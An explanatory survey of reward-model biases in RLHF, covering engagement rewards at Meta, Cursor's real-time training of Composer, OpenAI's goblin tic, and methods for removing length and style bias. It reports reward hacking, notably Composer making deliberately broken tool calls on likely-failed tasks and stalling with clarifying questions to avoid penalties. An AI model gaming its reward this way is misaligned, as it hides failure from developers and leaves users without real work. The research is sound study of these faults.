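For products designed to keep people engaged, users' behaviour is the goal as well as a possible reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely and often people engaged and 19.4% in how much the active users did.

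Nie and colleagues based their main reward on annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging. They also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions correlated well with the annotator-based reward, but the researchers judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

Users often gave their thumbs-up not to a clarifying question but to the full answer that came later, so the prediction model favoured verbose answers over questions. Users also tended to give thumbs-up, like hearts, at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. The predictions depended partly on the topic and on how happy the user already was. The team therefore used the predictions only to help rank sampled answers when choosing examples for fine-tuning.

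Annotators' judgements did not prevent exploitation either. Before the release of the twelfth version, a reward model scored that version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, however, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model, and users' behaviour exposed the problem. Perhaps the best use of such signals is to check a model that developers trained with something else. This check works for engagement because Meta wanted to increase it, but it would not reveal whether users were better off.

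### Whether users keep the work

A coding assistant offers a signal closer to usefulness, because users can keep or discard its edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on this behaviour and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

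Cursor collects real reactions to each new version, whereas Meta's heart model predicts reactions from text and can score answers that no user has seen. The reward model in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also requires fresh reactions because it takes users' implicit feedback as an input, so developers must show people new answers in every round of training. Using fresh reactions avoids prediction errors, but it also exposes users to any reward hacking as it develops.

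Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made a broken call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

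Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to hide from real users, who are trying to get work done. That is plausible when a hack leaves users with bad code and the reward records their dissatisfaction. In both of these cases, though, the fault lay in how Cursor turned behaviour into a score, and Cursor had to change the scoring rules. In the second case, Cursor's reward gave clarifying questions too much credit, whereas Meta found that thumbs-up ratings gave them too little.

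## Which other surface features get rewarded by accident?

A reward model can learn to favour any feature that is more common in winning answers, even if the feature did not make them win. Length is the best-studied example. Others include bullet points, technical vocabulary, agreement with the user and, in one case, mentions of goblins. Meta's model learned to say goodbye because farewells tended to get heart reactions.

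### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

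The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that many of the creature mentions came from an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did.

The instructions alone could explain part of that, so OpenAI also looked at the rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

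OpenAI does not give the size of the difference, but a small one could be enough. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the mention earns an extra 0.1 points. At a beta of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a goblin by exp(2), or about 7.4, so about seven answers in 1,000 would contain one. The average reward would rise by less than 0.001 points, which nobody would notice on a training chart.

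The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the personality training. The parallel rise fits this explanation, though a training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested it more directly.

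The habit also spread through training data. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning, and a model that learns from them can pick up a habit even after the original reward is gone. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that mentioned them. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction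 appeared twice. An instruction like this can suppress the habit in one product, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

Training a model's style can also affect its accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

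### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Goblins are an odd case, but reward models also favour features that appear in everyday answers. The double-rewrite experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four of these besides length. Applied to the road-salt question, they might look like this:

| Feature | Altered answer |
|---|---|
| Structure | The same explanation, split into bullet points |
| Jargon | "Dissolved ions induce freezing-point depression in the aqueous phase" |
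| Vagueness | "Salt affects ice in several ways and makes winter roads safer" |
| Agreement | "You're right, salt works by warming the ice" |

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of human judges, as they did for length. They tested vagueness with research questions, which call for specific answers, and agreement with questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy.

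The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and their choices conflicted in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted in more than half. The reward models chose the answer that agreed with the user slightly less often than people did, yet they still conflicted with the majority of people in about 40% of cases, because they favoured agreement on different questions. Language models acting as judges chose the agreeing answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

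The reward model's preference for lists is therefore hard to call an error. It could still cause trouble in training, since people who judge one answer at a time may like a list even if lists in every reply would annoy them.

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight imbalances in their data into much stronger preferences.

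As with length, a small lead in score is enough to produce a high preference rate when two answers are otherwise identical. A 54.4% majority corresponds to a lead of about 0.18 points, which other differences between the answers usually outweigh in ordinary data. A policy in training is closer to the case of otherwise identical answers, because it can add jargon to almost any answer without changing the rest.

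Like length, jargon was slightly more common in the answers that annotators chose, but people liked it less when it was the main difference between two answers. Perhaps the annotators valued the expertise that often comes with technical terms, and the reward models learned to reward the terms themselves.

### Agreement and confidence

Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so testing whether reward models favor agreement itself requires questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models multiple-choice questions and, for each model, kept only those where it scored the right answer highest. When they added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

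When the user suggested the right answer, the four newer reward models agreed 84% to nearly 100% of the time. A user's opinion is often useful evidence, so it is hard to remove the harmful agreement without losing the useful kind. A simple edit to the reward models' internals failed to do this.

A preference for confidence is easier to isolate. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, reward models' accuracy at choosing those answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not its answer is correct, much as training on thumbs-up ratings rewards flattery.

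### Current reward models

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured several of these preferences on one scale. They took pairs of answers that people had compared and had a Gemini model rewrite both answers, adding a feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A stronger Gemini model then discarded pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better. The table gives the share of correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting, for two newer and two older reward models.

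| Feature given to the worse answer | Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | Skywork-V2 (Llama) | Skywork v0.2 | GRM-Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive formatting | 22.2% | 20.4% | 46.8% | 50.2% |
| Length | 12.5% | 15.5% | 22.2% | 21.4% |
| Agreement or flattery | 10.5% | 13.7% | 13.6% | 16.6% |
| Specific-sounding details | 7.8% | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.8% |
| Confident tone | 7.0% | 6.3% | 21.6% | 28.1% |

Formatting misled six of the seven reward models in the study more often than length did, perhaps partly because developers have worked on length bias for years. The newer models are clearly better, and the table's figures probably still overstate how often these features mislead them. Across all the features tested, the rewriting turned 288 of the Llama-based Skywork-V2's correct choices into wrong ones, but also 243 wrong choices into correct ones. Some of the changes must therefore be noise from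 the rewriting rather than a preference for the feature.

Reward models do worse on real comparisons. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected votes from the Arena site in which people had preferred the shorter, less heavily formatted answer. Five reward models agreed with the voters only 20% to 51% of the time, averaging 33%. This partly reflects how the pairs were selected, since even a slight preference for longer, more heavily formatted answers lowers accuracy on pairs where people always chose the other one. But the selection doesn't explain the large differences between models.

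### How little biased data is enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) show in *From Lists to Emojis* how easily a reward model acquires such a preference. They first tested existing models on pairs of answers that differed in only one kind of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emoji in 87% of the pairs. FsfairX, one of the open reward models in the length experiments, preferred emoji in only 15% of pairs but bold text in 95.5%. They also found that the preferences of several models matched imbalances in their training data.

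They then created such an imbalance on purpose. From a set of about 71,600 preference pairs, they removed every answer that contained bold text or lists. They trained one reward model on what was left, and others on the same data plus a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
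| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

If the percentages refer to the full set, 0.14% is about 100 pairs, which was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. Ordinary data would probably need more pairs to have the same effect. The two answers in each added pair differed only in their formatting, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them, and the cleaned data contained no examples with the opposite preference.

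Training then amplified the preference in the policy. DPO made a Llama model use more bold text and lists, even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data. The effect was stronger with PPO and with a version of DPO that repeatedly samples new answers and scores them with the reward model. Each round gives the policy another chance to learn which features the reward model scores highly.

### Why reward models learn these features

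Like padding, these features are easy to produce, even when the policy can't answer the question. Zhang and colleagues note that formatting is much easier to change than the quality of the content. Good answers also often have these features, because instructions may need a list and an expert explanation may need technical terms. A reward model that favours these features will therefore often pick the right answer.

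Surface features are also easier to learn than quality. Bold text looks much the same in an answer about road salt as in one about tax law, so every pair that contains it trains the reward model on the same feature. Recognising a correct answer requires knowledge of ice in one case and taxes in the other, and few of the training pairs will help with either.

Some of these preferences may come from pretraining rather than from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the words that reward models favour to the pretrained models they were built on. This might also explain why Zhang and colleagues' reward model still slightly favoured bold text after they removed every example of it, although it did so in 57.5% of 200 pairs, which is only about two standard errors above an even split.

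### Why a rare word is harder to catch

A program can measure an answer's length and count its bullet points and bold words. A developer who plots average length during training will see it rise, even if they don't suspect a problem with the reward model. Jargon, vagueness and unjustified agreement are harder to measure because someone has to judge each answer in context, but developers at least know to look for them.

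Accuracy tests don't catch a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, because an answer that explains road salt correctly and calls the salt a little gremlin is still correct. The habit showed up in no evaluation score, and OpenAI learned of it from people who had read the answers. Nobody had a reason to count these words beforehand, and a count alone wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs in its data were there for good reason. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as an expression that recurs with little connection to what the moment requires, which a word count cannot establish.

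Benchmarks for reward models can also reward surface features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a widely used benchmark, for superficial clues to which answer was preferred. It found that markdown headers were a clue in the factual accuracy section, and teacher-like openings were a clue in the mathematics section. A reward model that favours either feature could therefore score higher.

Researchers have begun to search for preferences that nobody has named in advance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer. This covers rare words, but it could miss preferences that depend on context, since a reward model might score "goblin" highly only inside a playful metaphor and poorly alone. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them on altered answers. From 50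 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six suspicious preferences, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Those features are common, and a small sample can miss rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, a sample of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of containing none.

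## How can a preference for length be taken out of a reward model?

A developer can remove every mention of goblins from a dataset but can't remove length, because every answer has a length. A correction must stop the padded road-salt answer from earning its extra 0.4 points without taking points from answers that are longer because they contain more. Singhal and colleagues tried discarding preference pairs until long and short answers won equally often, but this did not reliably work. Newer methods rewrite the preference data, change how the reward model learns from it, or correct the finished model. Each depends on an assumption about how length and quality are related.

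### Rewriting the preference data

Kim and colleagues add pairs to the data in which either length or content changes while the other stays about the same. They start from pairs in which the preferred answer, A, is longer than the other answer, B:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each answer at the other's length, keeping its meaning. It also writes versions of the same length with worse content.
2. A reward model compares the original pair, then repeats the comparison with the rewritten answers. If its choice flips in more than half of these repeats, the method counts the original choice as length-biased.
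3. For each biased pair, the rewrites that caused a flip become new training pairs. For example, B now beats the shortened version of A.
4. Further pairs teach the reward model that A beats the version of A with worse content.

The researchers made about 945,000 rewritten pairs from 50,000 original ones. By their test, the reward model's choice was length-biased in 47% of the original pairs. The final training set had about 412,000 pairs.

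The method assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing content. A classifier that checked the rewrites rejected fewer than 1% of them, but RATE's examples showed that a rewriter can easily add or drop a fact. If GPT-4o-mini drops a necessary step when it shortens A, B may win because of the missing step, and the method will attribute the original preference for A to length bias. The new label comes from a reward model, and no person checks it.

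Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policy with PPO, using the reward model before and after this correction. With the corrected model, the policy's length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its answers became 45% shorter. This large improvement is hard to explain from the reward model's test results. The corrected model no longer favoured length, but its average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6%, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 48.6% before the correction. Its accuracy in the chat category fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

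### Separating length from quality during training

*ODIN* (2024), by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes the first to correlate with length, the second not to, and their sum to predict people's choices. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output. The method assumes that quality has no linear relationship with length. It can also miss a curved bias, because a score that rises up to 200 words and then falls can have zero correlation with length.

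ODIN's results vary with the set-up. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on their small OpenLLaMA model, the policy wrote answers about as short as those from their own method but won only 12.2% of the time after length control. So shorter answers alone don't explain why their own method succeeded. Other researchers tested ODIN on 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, where it did slightly better than an uncorrected reward model.

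Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length and penalise the reward model when its scores are distributed differently in different bins:

training loss = Bradley-Terry loss + lambda × sum of differences between bins

Maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between two bins and is zero when their score distributions are identical. Because it compares whole distributions, it can detect curved relationships that a correlation would miss.

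Suppose preferred answers score 2 on average and rejected ones 0, regardless of length, and people preferred 60% of the long answers but only 40% of the short ones. Long answers then average 1.2 and short ones 0.8. The basic version of the method penalises this gap even if every preference was sound. A second version, called conditional, compares long preferred answers only with short preferred answers, and long rejected answers only with short rejected ones. In this example, neither comparison shows a gap, so there is nothing to penalise. The conditional version needs only the weaker assumption that length is unrelated to quality among answers with the same label.

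Wang and colleagues report that both versions gave better win rates in their length experiment than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also tested flattery by putting "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the preferred answers. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, for 93% of the test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The basic version reduced this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%.

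### A curved relationship between length and score

A fixed penalty per word assumes that the bias grows steadily with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a small neural network learn the shape of the bias instead. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including whatever length bias it picks up.
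2. Train the small network to predict the reward model's scores from the answers' lengths alone. Its objective is to make its predictions correlate with the scores as strongly as possible.
3. Continue training the reward model on the preference data, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns every eight steps, so that the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

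The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. A linear penalty fits such a curve badly. If the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels it among answers of up to 100 tokens. But the penalty also lowers the score of a 200-token answer by a full point relative to a 100-token one, even though the bias added the same amount to both.

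The curve does not show how much of the rise is bias, because real differences in quality could produce the same shape. An answer of 20 tokens may often be too short to be useful, and each extra token may well add less value as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers, and that whether their preferences are independent of length remains an open question.

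The researchers used the corrected reward model to label 8,000 pairs of answers and trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on them with DPO. This model had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for a model trained on labels from the uncorrected reward model, and its answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. Its win rate without length control was also higher, at 67.3% compared with 61.7%. This is good evidence that the shorter answers were better, because a judge that favours length would have lowered this win rate.

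### Subtracting the average score for each length

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and developers often use one that somebody else trained. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to correct the scores without changing the model. The method fits a curve of score against length to a large collection of scored answers. To find the curve's value at a given length, it fits a straight line to answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then subtracts the value at each answer's length from that answer's score. On one ordinary processor, this takes 30 seconds for 300,000 answers.

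This example applies the method to five imaginary answers. Because there are so few, a single straight line has to cover every length. The best-fitting line is 0.72 + 0.004 × words.

| Answer | Words | Score | Score on the line | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why salt melts ice, concise | 80 | 1.0 | 1.04 | −0.04 |
| How to clear an icy car park, steps missing | 160 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
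| Why salt melts ice, padded | 240 | 1.4 | 1.68 | −0.28 |
| How salt damages concrete | 320 | 2.3 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| How to clear an icy car park, complete | 400 | 2.2 | 2.32 | −0.12 |

The correction works on the road-salt question, where the concise answer now scores higher than the padded one. It makes the scores worse on the car-park question, where the complete instructions are long because the job has many steps. Those instructions scored 0.7 points above the incomplete ones before the correction and now score 0.26 points below them.

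The line is too steep because its slope includes every increase in score with length, whether or not it is bias. The padded road-salt answer gained 0.4 points for 160 useless words, or 0.0025 per word. Subtracting 0.0025 per word would leave the two road-salt answers tied at 0.8 and keep the complete car-park instructions ahead, 1.2 to 1.1. The remaining 0.0015 points per word in the slope came from longer answers that deserved higher scores.

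Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for any two lengths, the true difference in quality between answers of those lengths averages zero. This is more plausible for some collections of answers than for others, and it fails whenever difficult questions get long, good answers and easy ones get short, mediocre ones.

In tests across 33 reward models, the method still reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.21, because the penalty made some models favour short answers. Applying the regression after a fixed penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average. Using regression-corrected scores instead of the original ones to choose training pairs for DPO raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

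Scores that barely correlate with length across many questions can still be biased within each question. In the worked example, the original scores rose with length within both questions, and the corrected scores fall with length within both. Fein and colleagues found a similar pattern when five reward models scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. The regression cut the average size of the correlation across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the models went from mildly favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. Best-of-N and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so they are affected by the correlation within each prompt, not the correlation across all answers.

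Training can also magnify an error in the fitted curve. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a critic's scores as the reward, and the uncorrected scores favoured short answers. Training without a correction shortened the model's answers by 35.2%. Subtracting the full length curve lengthened them by 33.6%, and two partial corrections changed their length by −4.2% and +12.8%. Removing the length trend from stored scores therefore did not make the policy neutral about length, and the best correction strength had to be chosen by observing training runs.

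### Editing the neurons that follow length

The remaining corrections change the reward model's internal calculations. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) adjust individual neurons, the units whose activations the network combines into a score. They run 500 benchmark examples through a reward model and measure how closely each neuron's activation follows five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the question's wording. They then fix each of the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at its median value, so that it has the same value for long and short answers.

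The method assumes that a neuron whose activation correlates with length carries little other information. But the neuron might respond to the number of distinct facts, which also rises with length, and fixing its value would remove useful information.

The effect depended heavily on the reward model. In GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, tuning selected about 21,500 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. When the edited model chose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, the best was longer than the worst 51.7% of the time, down from 54.9% before the edit. In the larger FsfairX, tuning selected only about 1,900 neurons, and the best answer was longer than the worst 63.4% of the time, compared with 63.2% before the edit.

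Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on these choices. Editing GRM raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%, and editing FsfairX raised it from 37.8% to 39.5%. The answers stayed about as long as before, so shorter answers do not explain the gains. With FsfairX, the local regression raised the length-controlled win rate further, to 43.1%, but lowered the ordinary win rate from 49.7% to 47.1%. Neuron editing raised the ordinary win rate to 51.2%. The researchers stress that their method avoids such trade-offs, but for FsfairX this may be because the edit changed its preference for length so little.

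### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues look for a pattern spread across many neurons. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over wordy correct solutions to mathematics problems, subtract the average over concise correct solutions to the same problems, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which represents wordiness. They then remove whatever part of h lies along it:

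corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

p · h measures the answer's wordiness as the reward model represents it. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, the correction subtracts p · h times the reward the model gives per unit of it. When a model penalises wordiness, that reward is negative, so the correction adds points back. The procedure can therefore correct a bias in either direction, which matters because several newer reward models undervalue wordy solutions.

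The table gives the share of questions on which each reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
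| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The edit almost closed the gap in most of the newer models without harming their accuracy on concise solutions. After the edit, the old DeBERTa model did slightly worse than guessing on both kinds of solution, showing that its scores had depended on little besides wordiness.

The researchers also tested the edit on best-of-64 selection for new mathematics questions. The edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, while the regression lowered it to 61.2%. Nearly all of the edit's gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues had to build a new direction by comparing each prompt's longest answers with its shortest. Because the longest and shortest answers also differ in content, this direction may include more than wordiness.

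### Which preferences resist removal

Fein and colleagues used the same kind of edit to test which faults of current reward models can be largely removed by editing a single direction. These include the preferences for length and for confident wording. After the edit, putting a hedge in front of a correct answer barely reduced the models' accuracy on average. The researchers also found that reward models favour answers at certain positions in a list of options. The edit greatly reduced this bias in DeBERTa, but less consistently in the other models.

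The edit worked less well on agreement with the user. With it, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed a user's wrong suggestion 16.0% of the time on one set of questions, down from 36.5%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, it followed the user only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. Harmful and useful agreement seem to share the same direction, so removing that direction removes both.

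The other fault that is hard to remove is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Style appears to be spread over several directions, and removing one direction did not reliably hide it.

Reward models do not always represent length along a single direction. After the researchers removed one direction from AllenAI's model, a simple classifier could no longer tell wordy solutions from concise ones, but it often still could after the same step in the smallest Skywork model. With further training, a reward model could learn to use the remaining information about length again.

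### Training without a reward model

DPO has no separate scores to correct, so the correction has to go into its training objective. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, do this with a length penalty, alpha. DPO predicts people's choices from a margin between two answers, and the penalty adds a term to it:

margin = beta × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer) + alpha × (length of the preferred answer − length of the rejected answer)

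Each log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's. The second term attributes part of each preference to length, so the policy doesn't have to learn that part.

In the road-salt example, 60 of 100 raters preferred the answer with 160 extra words. An alpha of 0.0025 per word gives the longer answer a margin of 0.4, which accounts for the whole majority. DPO weights each pair by the predicted probability of the opposite choice. At the start of training, when both log-ratios are zero, the 60 votes for the long answer each get a weight of 0.4 and the 40 votes for the short one each get 0.6. Each side totals 24, so training pushes towards neither answer. Without the length term, every vote would have a weight of 0.5, and the totals would be 30 to 20 in favour of the long answer.

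Like any fixed penalty, this counts against useful words as much as padding. It also doesn't correct for the fact that a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, which can give longer answers larger values. Lamparth and colleagues describe length bias on unfamiliar data as a structural weakness of objectives like DPO. *SamPO* (2024), another variant, makes the sums comparable across answers of different lengths.

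### What the corrections cost in accuracy

If length helps a reward model predict people's choices, removing its preference for length should lower accuracy. Overall accuracy hardly shows this, because gains on some pairs offset losses on others. The next table separates pairs in which length or style points to the better answer from those in which it points to the worse one. The first three rows come from Zhao and colleagues' tests of a Qwen2.5-7B reward model on Anthropic's preference data, and the others come from Shinoda and colleagues' tests on RM-Bench.

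| Correction | Overall | Longer or more styled answer is better | Shorter or plainer answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | 70.1% → 70.5% | 80.7% → 79.8% | 56.9% → 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% → 70.1% | 80.7% → 78.6% | 56.9% → 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 70.1% → 69.8% | 80.7% → 73.6% | 56.9% → 65.7% |
| Local regression, GRM | 68.0% → 68.9% | 86.7% → 69.5% | 45.7% → 67.0% |
| Local regression, FsfairX | 71.3% → 71.3% | 88.4% → 59.6% | 49.8% → 80.1% |
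| Neuron editing, GRM | 68.0% → 68.6% | 86.7% → 86.2% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| Neuron editing, FsfairX | 71.3% → 71.2% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 49.8% → 49.0% |

The corrections that most improve accuracy when the better answer is short also tend to reduce it most when the better answer is long. Zhao and colleagues argue that this drop doesn't reflect a loss of ability, because a model that always picks the longer answer would score 100% in the middle column without understanding anything. They are largely right, and their policy's better win rates support the argument. But the 7 points that FiMi-RM lost in that column could also include some long answers that deserved to win, and the accuracy figures alone can't distinguish those from answers that had been favored only for their length.

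The regression left GRM almost equally accurate in both columns, roughly as we would expect from a scorer that ignores length and style. The same procedure reversed FsfairX's preference, from long, styled answers to short, plain ones. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the correction had done nothing.

Direction removal seems to reduce accuracy only slightly by comparison. It lowered the five reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest losses were about 2 points. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but their statistical test only ruled out a drop of 5 points or more, which is as large as the gap between the five best models on that benchmark.

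### Keeping length where the question calls for it

The car-park instructions lost because the regression applied one standard of length to every question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, instead treat length as something an answer may need. They warn that existing corrections often go too far. Their method analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward for length to suit it.

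If such an analysis added 0.0015 points per word on the car-park question and nothing on the road-salt question, the complete instructions would score 0.48 and the incomplete ones 0.38, and the concise road-salt answer would keep its lead. The method depends on predicting from the question alone how much length is useful. If the analysis overestimated this for the car park and added 0.004 points per word, padding those instructions would raise their score as much as it did before the correction.

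Another way to account for the question is to compare an answer's length only with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* does during GRPO. In its chat experiments, answers grew longer as their quality improved, then shortened once quality levelled off, while under plain GRPO they grew throughout. The complete instructions would still lose some reward for being longer than the incomplete ones, but they would score higher overall if the shorter answer lost more reward for its missing steps.

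The user can also state a length limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) adds word limits to the prompts in existing preference data and trains models to respect them. If the road-salt question came with a limit of 100 words, the 240-word answer would lose to the 80-word one even if raters had originally preferred it. With a limit of 300 words, both answers would comply and the original preference would stand. Length then becomes part of what the user asked for, and a program can check it. But most people don't state a limit, and when they do, a model can still pad its answer up to it.

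## How can one tell whether a correction removed the bias or moved it?

Many studies judge a correction by the length-controlled win rate of the policy it produces. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, designed this measure for a benchmark of 805 user requests. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each of a model's answers with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo. The ordinary win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what this rate would be if both answers were equally long, so they fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

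log-odds of winning = model term + question term + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and the question term accounts for some questions being harder than others. The coefficient c, which is separate for each model, measures how strongly length goes with winning. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph has less effect than the first. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero for every question, convert the remaining log-odds to probabilities and average them.

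Suppose the model and question terms add up to −0.4 on some question, c is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, which brings the log-odds to 0.36 and the chance of winning to 59%. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

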